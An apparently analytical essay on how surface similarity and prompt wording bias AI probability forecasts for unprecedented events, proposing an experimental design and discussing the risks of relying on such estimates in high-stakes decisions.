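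People also depend on surface similarity to some extent. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) notes that people prefer analogies based on shared relations, but that surface similarity affects which ones they recall. The relevance raters should therefore read versions of the passages without names or topics, such as "An agreement whose members each gained by leaving the work to others met its target". They may also find it easier to say which of two passages is more relevant than to give each a number. Jhang describes an earlier project that switched to such comparisons because people who stated probabilities directly rarely agreed.

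### Correcting for noise and added text

Suppose a model answers the same prompt repeatedly and its log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two single answers will differ by about 0.56 on average by chance. With 20 answers to each of two prompts, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.16. Collecting 20 answers per prompt for 60 questions with 12 prompts each requires 14,400 answers per model. This is feasible, since Jhang's study of hearsay planned 23,400 answers across 15 model configurations.

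Random rises and falls cancel out in an average of signed changes, but so do real effects if a passage raises some forecasts and lowers others. Squared differences avoid this. If the standard deviation is σ and the passage shifts a forecast by d, the squared difference between single answers with and without the passage averages

2σ² + d²

If σ = 0.5, the squared difference between two repeats of one prompt averages 0.50. If adding the passage raises that average to 0.66, d² is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16, so the typical shift is 0.4 in log-odds.

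The placebo correction removes the effect of merely adding text. Lu and Zhang also gave one system fabricated articles supporting "yes" or "no". Relative to forecasts made with balanced articles, the "yes" articles raised forecasts by 0.179 on average and the "no" articles lowered them by 0.133. Without this correction, the effects were much further apart, at 0.215 and 0.097, because balanced articles had themselves raised forecasts by 0.036.

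The average of the two effects is 0.156 with or without the correction, because a general rise adds to one and reduces the other by the same amount. Jhang uses this property to cancel out the initial estimate. Including both successes and failures therefore protects the main result even if the placebos are imperfect.

The unfinished stories also include an unrelated topic, which Lu and Zhang's placebos did not. If the story about a gas-treaty play raises forecasts more than the story about a lighthouse keeper, the topic alone has an effect.

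Answers of 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds and cannot move further in one direction. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates made such answers less common, but in most configurations it also made the model respond less to new information. Asking for odds such as "1 in 400" may be better, as long as every version of the question uses the same format.

### The regression

For each passage with a result, the researcher calculates D, the change in log-odds from its placebo. If the passage reports a failure, D is multiplied by −1, so that a positive value always means the forecast moved towards the result in the passage. The regression is

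D = b₀ + b₁S + b₂R + b₃F + b₄SF + b₅RF + error

S is rated surface similarity and R is rated relevance, both on a scale from 0 to 1. F measures how scarce precedents are. A simple choice is F = 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of close precedents, so F is 1 when there are none and 0.1 when there are nine. The effect of surface similarity is b₁ + b₄F, and the effect of relevance is b₂ + b₅F.

The error term should allow for answers that share a question, passage or wording, since these are not independent. Michaelov and colleagues did this for models and sentences. Leaving out a related variable can also mislead. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), one measure of semantic similarity correlated at almost 0.7 with word frequency, so a regression on similarity alone would have mixed up the two effects.

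The following example uses invented numbers, S and R values of exactly 0 or 1, and only passages that report success. All the placebos give 10%.

| Passage | No precedents: forecast (D) | Nine precedents: forecast (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, low similarity | 10% (0.00) | 10% (0.00) |
| Irrelevant, high similarity | 17% (0.61) | 11% (0.11) |
| Relevant, low similarity | 20% (0.81) | 12% (0.20) |
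| Relevant, high similarity | 31% (1.40) | 13% (0.30) |

Fitting the equation to these eight values gives b₁ = 0.04, b₄ = 0.56, b₂ = 0.13 and b₅ = 0.67, with b₀ and b₃ close to zero. Without precedents, surface similarity adds 0.04 + 0.56, or 0.60, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. With nine precedents it adds only 0.10. If a real study found these values with narrow intervals, it would support both parts of the hypothesis.

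Other results would point to other explanations:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Surface similarity matters more when precedents are scarce | b₄ is above 0, and irrelevant but similar passages move forecasts of unprecedented events |
| Surface similarity matters equally for all events | b₁ is above 0 and b₄ is near 0 |
| Random variation | Single answers differ, but b₁ and b₄ are near 0 after averaging |
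| Missing facts | b₁ or b₄ is above 0 at first, but both are near 0 when the prompt includes the decisive facts |
| Reasonable use of evidence | b₁ and b₄ are near 0, while b₂ or b₅ is above 0 |

A relevant case should change an estimate more when there are few others, so a positive b₅ is not a sign of error. To test for missing facts, the researcher has to rerun the whole experiment with a fact sheet in every prompt.

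### Hidden relevance and recognised experiments

A passage that the researcher considers irrelevant may still contain information. A theatre's successful appeal for a play about a gas treaty might suggest that the public cares about the subject, which could put pressure on governments. In the invented example, the surface effect without precedents is 0.60 and the relevance effect is 0.80. Hidden relevance could explain the whole surface effect only if the passage about the play were three-quarters as relevant as a real agreement with matching incentives. Raters would be unlikely to overlook that much relevance. If the surface effect were only 0.08, the passage would need to be just a tenth as relevant as the agreement, and the result would be hard to interpret.

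The user's choice of passage can also be informative. To account for this, half of the prompts could state that a computer picked the passage at random from a large collection. If the surface effect disappears in those prompts, that would be consistent with reasonable trust in the user. Similarly, the strong models in Jhang's anchoring study used "reliable" numbers and disregarded random ones.

Models may also recognise the experiment. Published stories such as the one about the teacher are probably in their training data, so the passages must be new. A new passage about a theatre would still look out of place before a question about a treaty, and a model may ignore it because the prompt resembles a test. Bose's results on framing showed how much a model's choices can change when the prompt names the experiment. Placing the passage among several ordinary search results would make it less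 conspicuous. The researcher could also ask the model, in separate conversations, what each prompt was for, and check whether the surface effect was smaller for the prompts it recognised as tests.

### One experiment, 2,430 versions

Results can depend heavily on choices that seem unimportant. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an earlier finding that formatting changes, such as different separator characters, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive. Inani and colleagues cite a similar problem with GPT-4 on story analogies, where it was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second.

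Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how many defensible versions a single study can have. The demonstration measured anchoring with nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between anchors, three ways of presenting the anchor and five questions, and analysed the results with and without outliers. Multiplying these choices gives 2,430 versions.

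The anchoring index was negative in some versions, near zero in others and above 1 in others, while typical human values are 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could choose which versions to report and so conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from anchors. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

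Some of this variation is to be expected, because anchors should matter less on questions whose answers a model knows. The demonstration shows that a result from one prompt and one model is weak evidence about models in general. It doesn't show which factors caused the variation, and Vaccaro does not present it as a measurement of how strongly models anchor.

The same freedom would be a problem for a test of surface similarity. Suppose surface similarity has no effect, and a researcher tries 20 independent wordings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one gives a significant result. Preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data) makes it harder to report only the significant results.

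Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because an experiment that cheap and quick is easy to repeat until something works. The argument is persuasive, since readers normally cannot see the failed attempts. Any single preregistered wording is arbitrary, however, so the solution is to register a set of wordings and models, together with a rule for combining the results, and then report every result.

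The plan for the surface-similarity test should specify the formula for F, how to handle answers of 0%, and the smallest effect that matters. If that limit were 0.2 in log-odds, a change from 2% to 2.4% would count as negligible. Several people should write the questions and passages, because repeating one wording a thousand times would only measure how the model responds to that wording.

The plan should also state what would count against the hypothesis, as *Free Energy Heuristics* did. It predicted that longer reasoning would reduce accuracy on questions about novel situations, and set thresholds for confirmation and refutation in advance. The estimated fall was 17.3 percentage points, well above the 6 points required. Here, an interval for b₄ entirely below 0.2 would count against the claim that scarce precedents make surface similarity much more influential. Because reasoning length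 affected accuracy in that study, it should be kept the same in all conditions here.

### Invariance, coherence and accuracy

The theatre passages are an invariance test, which checks whether an estimate stays the same when it should. Coherence tests, such as searching for Dutch books, check whether several estimates can all be right at once. Accuracy tests compare estimates with outcomes.

| Test | What a failure shows | What can still be wrong after a pass |
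|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Something that should not matter changed the estimate | The model may ignore relevant evidence too |
| Coherence | The estimates contradict each other | All of them may rest on the same misleading resemblance |
| Accuracy | The forecasts were poor on the questions that resolved | The model may do badly on new or rare events |

Similarly, Eliseev and Seleznev say that failing one of their fake date tests casts serious doubt on a forecasting method, but passing does not prove that the method is free of bias.

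A model that ignored all context would pass every invariance test and still be a bad forecaster. It might also score well on other measures. In Lu and Zhang's sample, where 15% of the events happened, a constant forecast of 15% had a Brier score of 0.127, better than the scores of 0.159 to 0.250 for all five system configurations they tested without added articles. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a constant base-rate forecast for this reason.

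The relevant passages in the crossed test would reveal such a model, because b₂ and b₅ would also be near zero. Sadhu and colleagues found a related failure in logic puzzles, where several models correctly classified an update as weakening a conclusion but kept the conclusion. A researcher could test for this directly by asking the model which way a passage should move its forecast, then checking whether the forecast moves that way.

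The crossed test cannot establish how large a model's response should be. If raters say only which passages matter more, a relevance effect of 0.80 could be too small or too large. Jhang's study has the same limit because the data it uses record only the direction in which each sentence should move an estimate.

Making forecasts coherent also does not show whether they depend on surface similarity. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) generates related questions for each event, including its opposite, a full set of alternatives and a series of broader events. A small model then revises all the forecasts together. This can remove contradictions between the forecasts, but not an error they all share because of a misleading resemblance.

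A researcher could run the crossed test on several hundred questions that have precedents and resolve soon, then use the outcomes to check whether the forecasts that moved most in response to irrelevant but similar passages were also the least accurate. If they were, a large surface effect on a forecast of an unprecedented event would be a reason to distrust that forecast, years before anyone could score it.

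## Relying on these estimates in new high-stakes decisions

How much harm a shifted estimate does depends on the decision. Suppose a city has bought a new kind of automated water system. No system of this kind has ever failed badly, but a bad failure would cost $1 billion, and a back-up that prevents the damage costs $10 million. If only the expected cost matters, the city should buy the back-up when the probability of failure p, multiplied by the loss L, exceeds the cost C of the precaution:

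p > C / L

Here the threshold is 1%. If the estimate rises from 0.8% to 1.3%, the expected loss rises from $8 million to $13 million, and the city should now buy the back-up. The same half-point rise from 20% to 20.5% raises the expected loss from $200 million to $205 million, and the city should buy the back-up either way. That is also true of a rise from 20% to 29%, which is the same shift in log-odds as from 0.8% to 1.3%.

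The threshold depends on how much the precaution reduces the risk. If the back-up only halves the risk, the city should buy it when p exceeds 2%. A city that could never recover from a $1 billion loss should use a threshold lower than C/L.

An error that reverses the city's choice doesn't always cost much. The expected loss is $2 million if the city buys the back-up when the true probability is 0.8%, and $3 million if it doesn't buy when the true probability is 1.3%. Large errors cost far more. Suppose the true probability is 5%, but a model estimates 0.5% because the new system's description resembles that of an older, reliable one. Going without the back-up then costs the city $40 million more in expectation than buying it.

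### When a ranking survives a shift

An agency that can fund only a few precautions may need a ranking of risks more than exact probabilities. Suppose a model gives three new risks probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Doubling the odds of all three raises the probabilities to about 1%, 2% and 5.8% but keeps their order.

A ranking by expected loss can change even when the log-odds of every risk shift by the same amount. A 40% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $40 million, and a 3% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $30 million. Doubling the odds raises these probabilities to 57% and 5.8%, so the expected losses become $57 million and $58 million. The rarer risk now ranks first because doubling the odds nearly doubles a small probability but raises a large one by a smaller proportion.

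Surface similarity is unlikely to shift every estimate equally, since some new risks sound like famous disasters and others don't. Suppose two risks have probabilities of 1% and 1.5%, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If the first sounds like a famous disaster and this raises its estimated log-odds by 0.6, its estimate becomes 1.8%, which ranks it above the second if the second's estimate hasn't shifted. The ranking stays correct only if the first risk's upward shift exceeds the second's by less than the original gap.

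### A forecast that its reader set aside

In the same July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay as the question about colds, Alexander asked AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently committed its money and energy to bringing about such a treaty.

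He set both numbers aside. He reasoned that these systems have a good record on questions such as who will win the next election, but much less of a record on long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He added that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecasts that really challenged his worldview.

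His first reason is fair, but it applies equally to colds in 2040, where he found the forecasters' agreement encouraging. The second is weaker because the experts' advantage is in judging how fast AI improves, while a treaty also depends on whether two rival governments would accept limits and inspections. The essay reports the two numbers without the reasoning behind them, so readers can't tell whether the systems' estimates account for the governments' incentives or are based only on the treaty's resemblance to other ambitious ones.

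Alexander could also have given the forecasts some weight. If he had started at 10% and averaged that with a combined AI forecast of 1.5% in log-odds, he would have ended at 4%. Someone who accepts only the forecasts that support a plan will never change the plan because of a forecast.

Even with a 1% chance of a treaty, the money might not have been wasted, because its value depends on how much it raises that chance. A $50 million campaign that raises the chance from 0.5% to 1% is worthwhile if the treaty is worth more than $10 billion.

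That is a causal question, and Alexander's later essay explains how it differs from a conditional one. A forecaster who is asked how likely a treaty is if donors spend heavily might give a high number because donors tend to spend when governments already seem interested. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether AI systems can distinguish the two kinds of question. It has them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

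The forecast could affect the outcome. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If donors gave up on the treaty because of a 1% forecast, they would make it less likely.

### Why agreement between systems is weak evidence

Low estimates from two rival companies are weaker confirmation than they appear, because their systems can easily make the same mistake. Systems of this kind usually run on one of a few general-purpose models and search the same web.

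Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Averaging n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of r reduces random error as much as averaging

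n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2.

The correlation of 0.77 overstates how many mistakes the models share, because some of it comes from the unpredictability of the events. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, and their errors would be identical whichever way it landed. The figure for people also comes from other research, possibly on different tasks. Still, all three models share a bias toward "yes", overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 points on average.

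Combining different models helps because similar ones add little to each other. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. These differences are small, come from a single tournament and have no confidence intervals.

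Aitchison and colleagues also state the identity behind this result, which is that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance between them. The treaty forecasts of 1% and 2.2% average 1.6%, and each is 0.6 points from that, so averaging improves on their mean Brier score by only 0.000036. Aitchison and colleagues' own pipeline would be no use for the treaty or the water system, because it raises every combined forecast below 5% to 5%, and the city would therefore buy the back-up whatever probabilities the models gave.

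### The case against relying on models, and the replies

Decisions about new risks often depend on whether a small probability is just above or just below a threshold. Irrelevant features of a prompt can move a model's estimate, perhaps most when an event has no precedent and there are therefore no outcomes to reveal the error. The user may supply those features. For example, an official who worries about the water system might paste in articles about cyberattacks elsewhere, get a higher estimate, and take it as independent support for the worry.

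The weak point in this argument is that the effect may be small in strong models. Random numbers hardly moved the estimates of two strong models, and the forecasts that balanced articles raised came from small models. Nobody has measured how much surface similarity moves a strong model's forecast of an unprecedented event. If the shift were 0.1 in log-odds, it could reverse the city's choice only when the estimate was already between about 0.9% and 1.1%.

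Defenders of AI advice can also reply that human advisers are no better. GPT-5 made conjunction errors about a third as often as people did, and in 2020 young Americans overestimated their risk of dying from Covid several hundredfold. Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that even specialists predicted political and economic events barely better than chance.

On this view, a model's estimate should be compared with the best alternative the decision-maker actually has. Few people can pay a team of superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars and wait weeks for an answer. The best AI systems now roughly match such forecasters on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a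 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

The comparison depends heavily on which AI system and which people the decision-maker can consult. In the summer tournament that Wilson describes, the top ten bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points per question. Human crowds also have weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which the crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

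The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study did not isolate the reason, but people may have thought harder about the question because they had an assistant to argue with.

If so, part of the benefit came from the process of forecasting. Harford argues that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Engineers who spend a day working out how the water system could fail may learn where to put the back-up, which they couldn't learn from an estimate of 0.8%.

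The comparison with the best alternative considers one decision-maker at a time. A model that is better than each adviser it replaces could still be worse if everyone uses it. Suppose 20 cities buy the same water system, and each city's adviser has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. On average, two cities miss it, whether they have 20 independent advisers or share one model. But the chance that all 20 miss it is negligible with independent advisers and 10% with one model that gives them all the same answer. Sharing the model is therefore worse if 20 failures are more than ten times as bad as two, for example because cities normally send each other emergency water.

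Sensitivity to wording partly weakens this objection, because officials in different cities will phrase the question differently and get different errors. But an error that comes from the system's name, or from articles that every search returns, will be the same in all 20 cities.

Spiro looked for signs that models' errors had already spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but mainly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and people on Metaculus are probably less likely than most to defer to a chatbot.

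Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors by topic already correlated strongly with the models' errors (r = 0.87). This correlation is based on only five topics, but it is consistent with models learning human biases from human writing. A person who checks a model's estimate may therefore make the same mistake independently.

### Models as advisers in simulated crises

Most studies of models as policy advisers ask for a course of action instead of a probability. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. No such crisis has led to nuclear war, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. They changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each prompt to eight models five times,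 with the options in random order.

An official who asks a model a question only once can't tell whether it would give the same answer again. A model's five answers were all the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others.

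The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because a country's name carries information about its policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier foreign-policy test in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. The tasks and models differed, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a country's name has a stable effect.

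Adding sentences also changed the advice. One set, which said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five models. A threat to a country's survival is a relevant fact, so some of the increase may be reasonable. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human baseline, so it can show that advice is unstable but not that it is wrong.

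In another simulation, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. A deadline changes what each side gains by waiting, so a good strategist should respond to it. But a ministry that tested these models only in open-ended scenarios would have badly misjudged them.

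Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed. So the argument that human advisers are at least as biased as models doesn't hold for every kind of advice.

There is little public evidence of institutions relying on AI forecasts for decisions of this kind. The investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, but its technical report covers the system's accuracy, not how the firm uses the forecasts. Governments are trying out related tools. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of Policy Atlas, a tool from the British charity Nesta, with users including 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care. Policy Atlas finds and summarises evidence about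 policies around the world rather than forecasting. Someone still has to decide which foreign policies are comparable to a new one, though, and surface similarity can mislead them too.

### Remedies and their test results

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions from ForecastBench. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the score; negative changes are improvements.

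| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often the event would happen in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, as a starting point | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Caution about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, the only statistically significant change in the table was the harm from Bayesian reasoning. The first two prompts did significantly better than the plain one in a simpler analysis that the researchers had also planned in advance. In a second study with six models, a prompt combining those two improved the score by only 0.004, which could easily be chance.

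These two prompts tell the model to think of similar events. For an unprecedented event, surface similarity could mislead the model when it chooses those events, so the prompts might give a bad comparison more weight. The anti-anchoring prompt produced forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did, at an average distance of 11.9 points, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request. If it also pulls small probabilities towards 50%, it could easily push them over a 1% threshold.

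Another remedy is to average several forecasts. Asking for several estimates in one reply did not reliably help in earlier experiments, but Alur and colleagues got better results by repeating the whole process, including the search for news. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of their system had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better), and the mean of ten runs had 0.1140. When another model read and combined the ten forecasts, the score was 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The best version scored 0.1125. It used a supervisor that searched for evidence on the points where the runs disagreed and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in the change.

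The median of the ten runs scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either. For a rare event, though, the choice can change the decision. If nine runs give the water system a 0.5% chance of failure and one gives it 10%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 1.45%, on opposite sides of the threshold. The tenth run may have relied on an irrelevant article, or it may be the only one that found a flaw in the system, so someone has to read its reasoning and check. Averaging also doesn't correct the error when a resemblance misleads all ten runs.

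Statistical calibration adjusts a model's final probability estimate. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, so they multiplied the log-odds by the square root of 3 (about 1.73). This is a form of Platt scaling, a standard correction, and it improved the mean of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

The correction shrinks small probabilities sharply, turning 1% into 0.035% and 5% into 0.6%, so the city would buy the back-up only if the original estimate were above 6.6%. It keeps the probabilities in the same order, but it multiplies any shift due to surface similarity by 1.73.

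Neither group reports separate results for events without precedent, so nobody knows whether these remedies work for such events. One of the hundreds of questions that Alur and colleagues used was whether an AI cyberattack would cause an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025, which would have been unprecedented. They caution that high-stakes decisions still need human oversight. The nearest test of new situations is *Free Energy Heuristics*, where longer reasoning made answers less accurate, so advice that works on ordinary questions may fail on new ones.

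### What to report with an estimate

The city can still get something useful from a model if it looks for these errors. It should calculate its threshold and decide whether the question suits the model before it sees the model's estimate, so that it is harder to dismiss the estimate for being unwelcome. Its engineers should also write down beforehand how the system could fail and how likely they think failure is, so that the model's answer does not influence theirs.

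Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each prompt and reporting how often the answers agree. They also suggest checking whether fixed options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. If the city uses several agents, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends reporting how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. The city should keep the original probabilities beside any corrected ones, since raising all lower estimates to 5% or multiplying the log-odds could alone determine the decision.

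It should also ask the question in different words and with different reference classes. The results might look like this, where each invented number is the median of 20 answers:

| Version of the question | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0.8% |
| Chance that the system does not fail, subtracted from 100% | 0.9% |
| Same facts, in words that recall a famous cyberattack | 1.3% |
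| Starting from failures of older water systems | 0.5% |
| Starting from failures of automated power grids | 1.6% |

The first three versions contain the same facts, so a gap between 0.8% and 1.3% is an error unless it is within the noise floor. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide the gap. The difference between the last two estimates is more justified, because the past cases may have different causes. Running the model again won't show which cases are the better guide, but the engineers may be able to tell. If the new system depends on a single control centre, as the failed power grids did, the city should give more weight to the 1.6% estimate and buy the back-up.

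If the engineers can't tell, the city can compare the two possible mistakes. Buying the back-up when the true chance is 0.5% wastes an expected $5 million, and not buying it when the true chance is 1.6% loses an expected $6 million. These costs are close enough that the city could reasonably buy the back-up out of caution, as long as it doesn't present the model's estimate as the reason.
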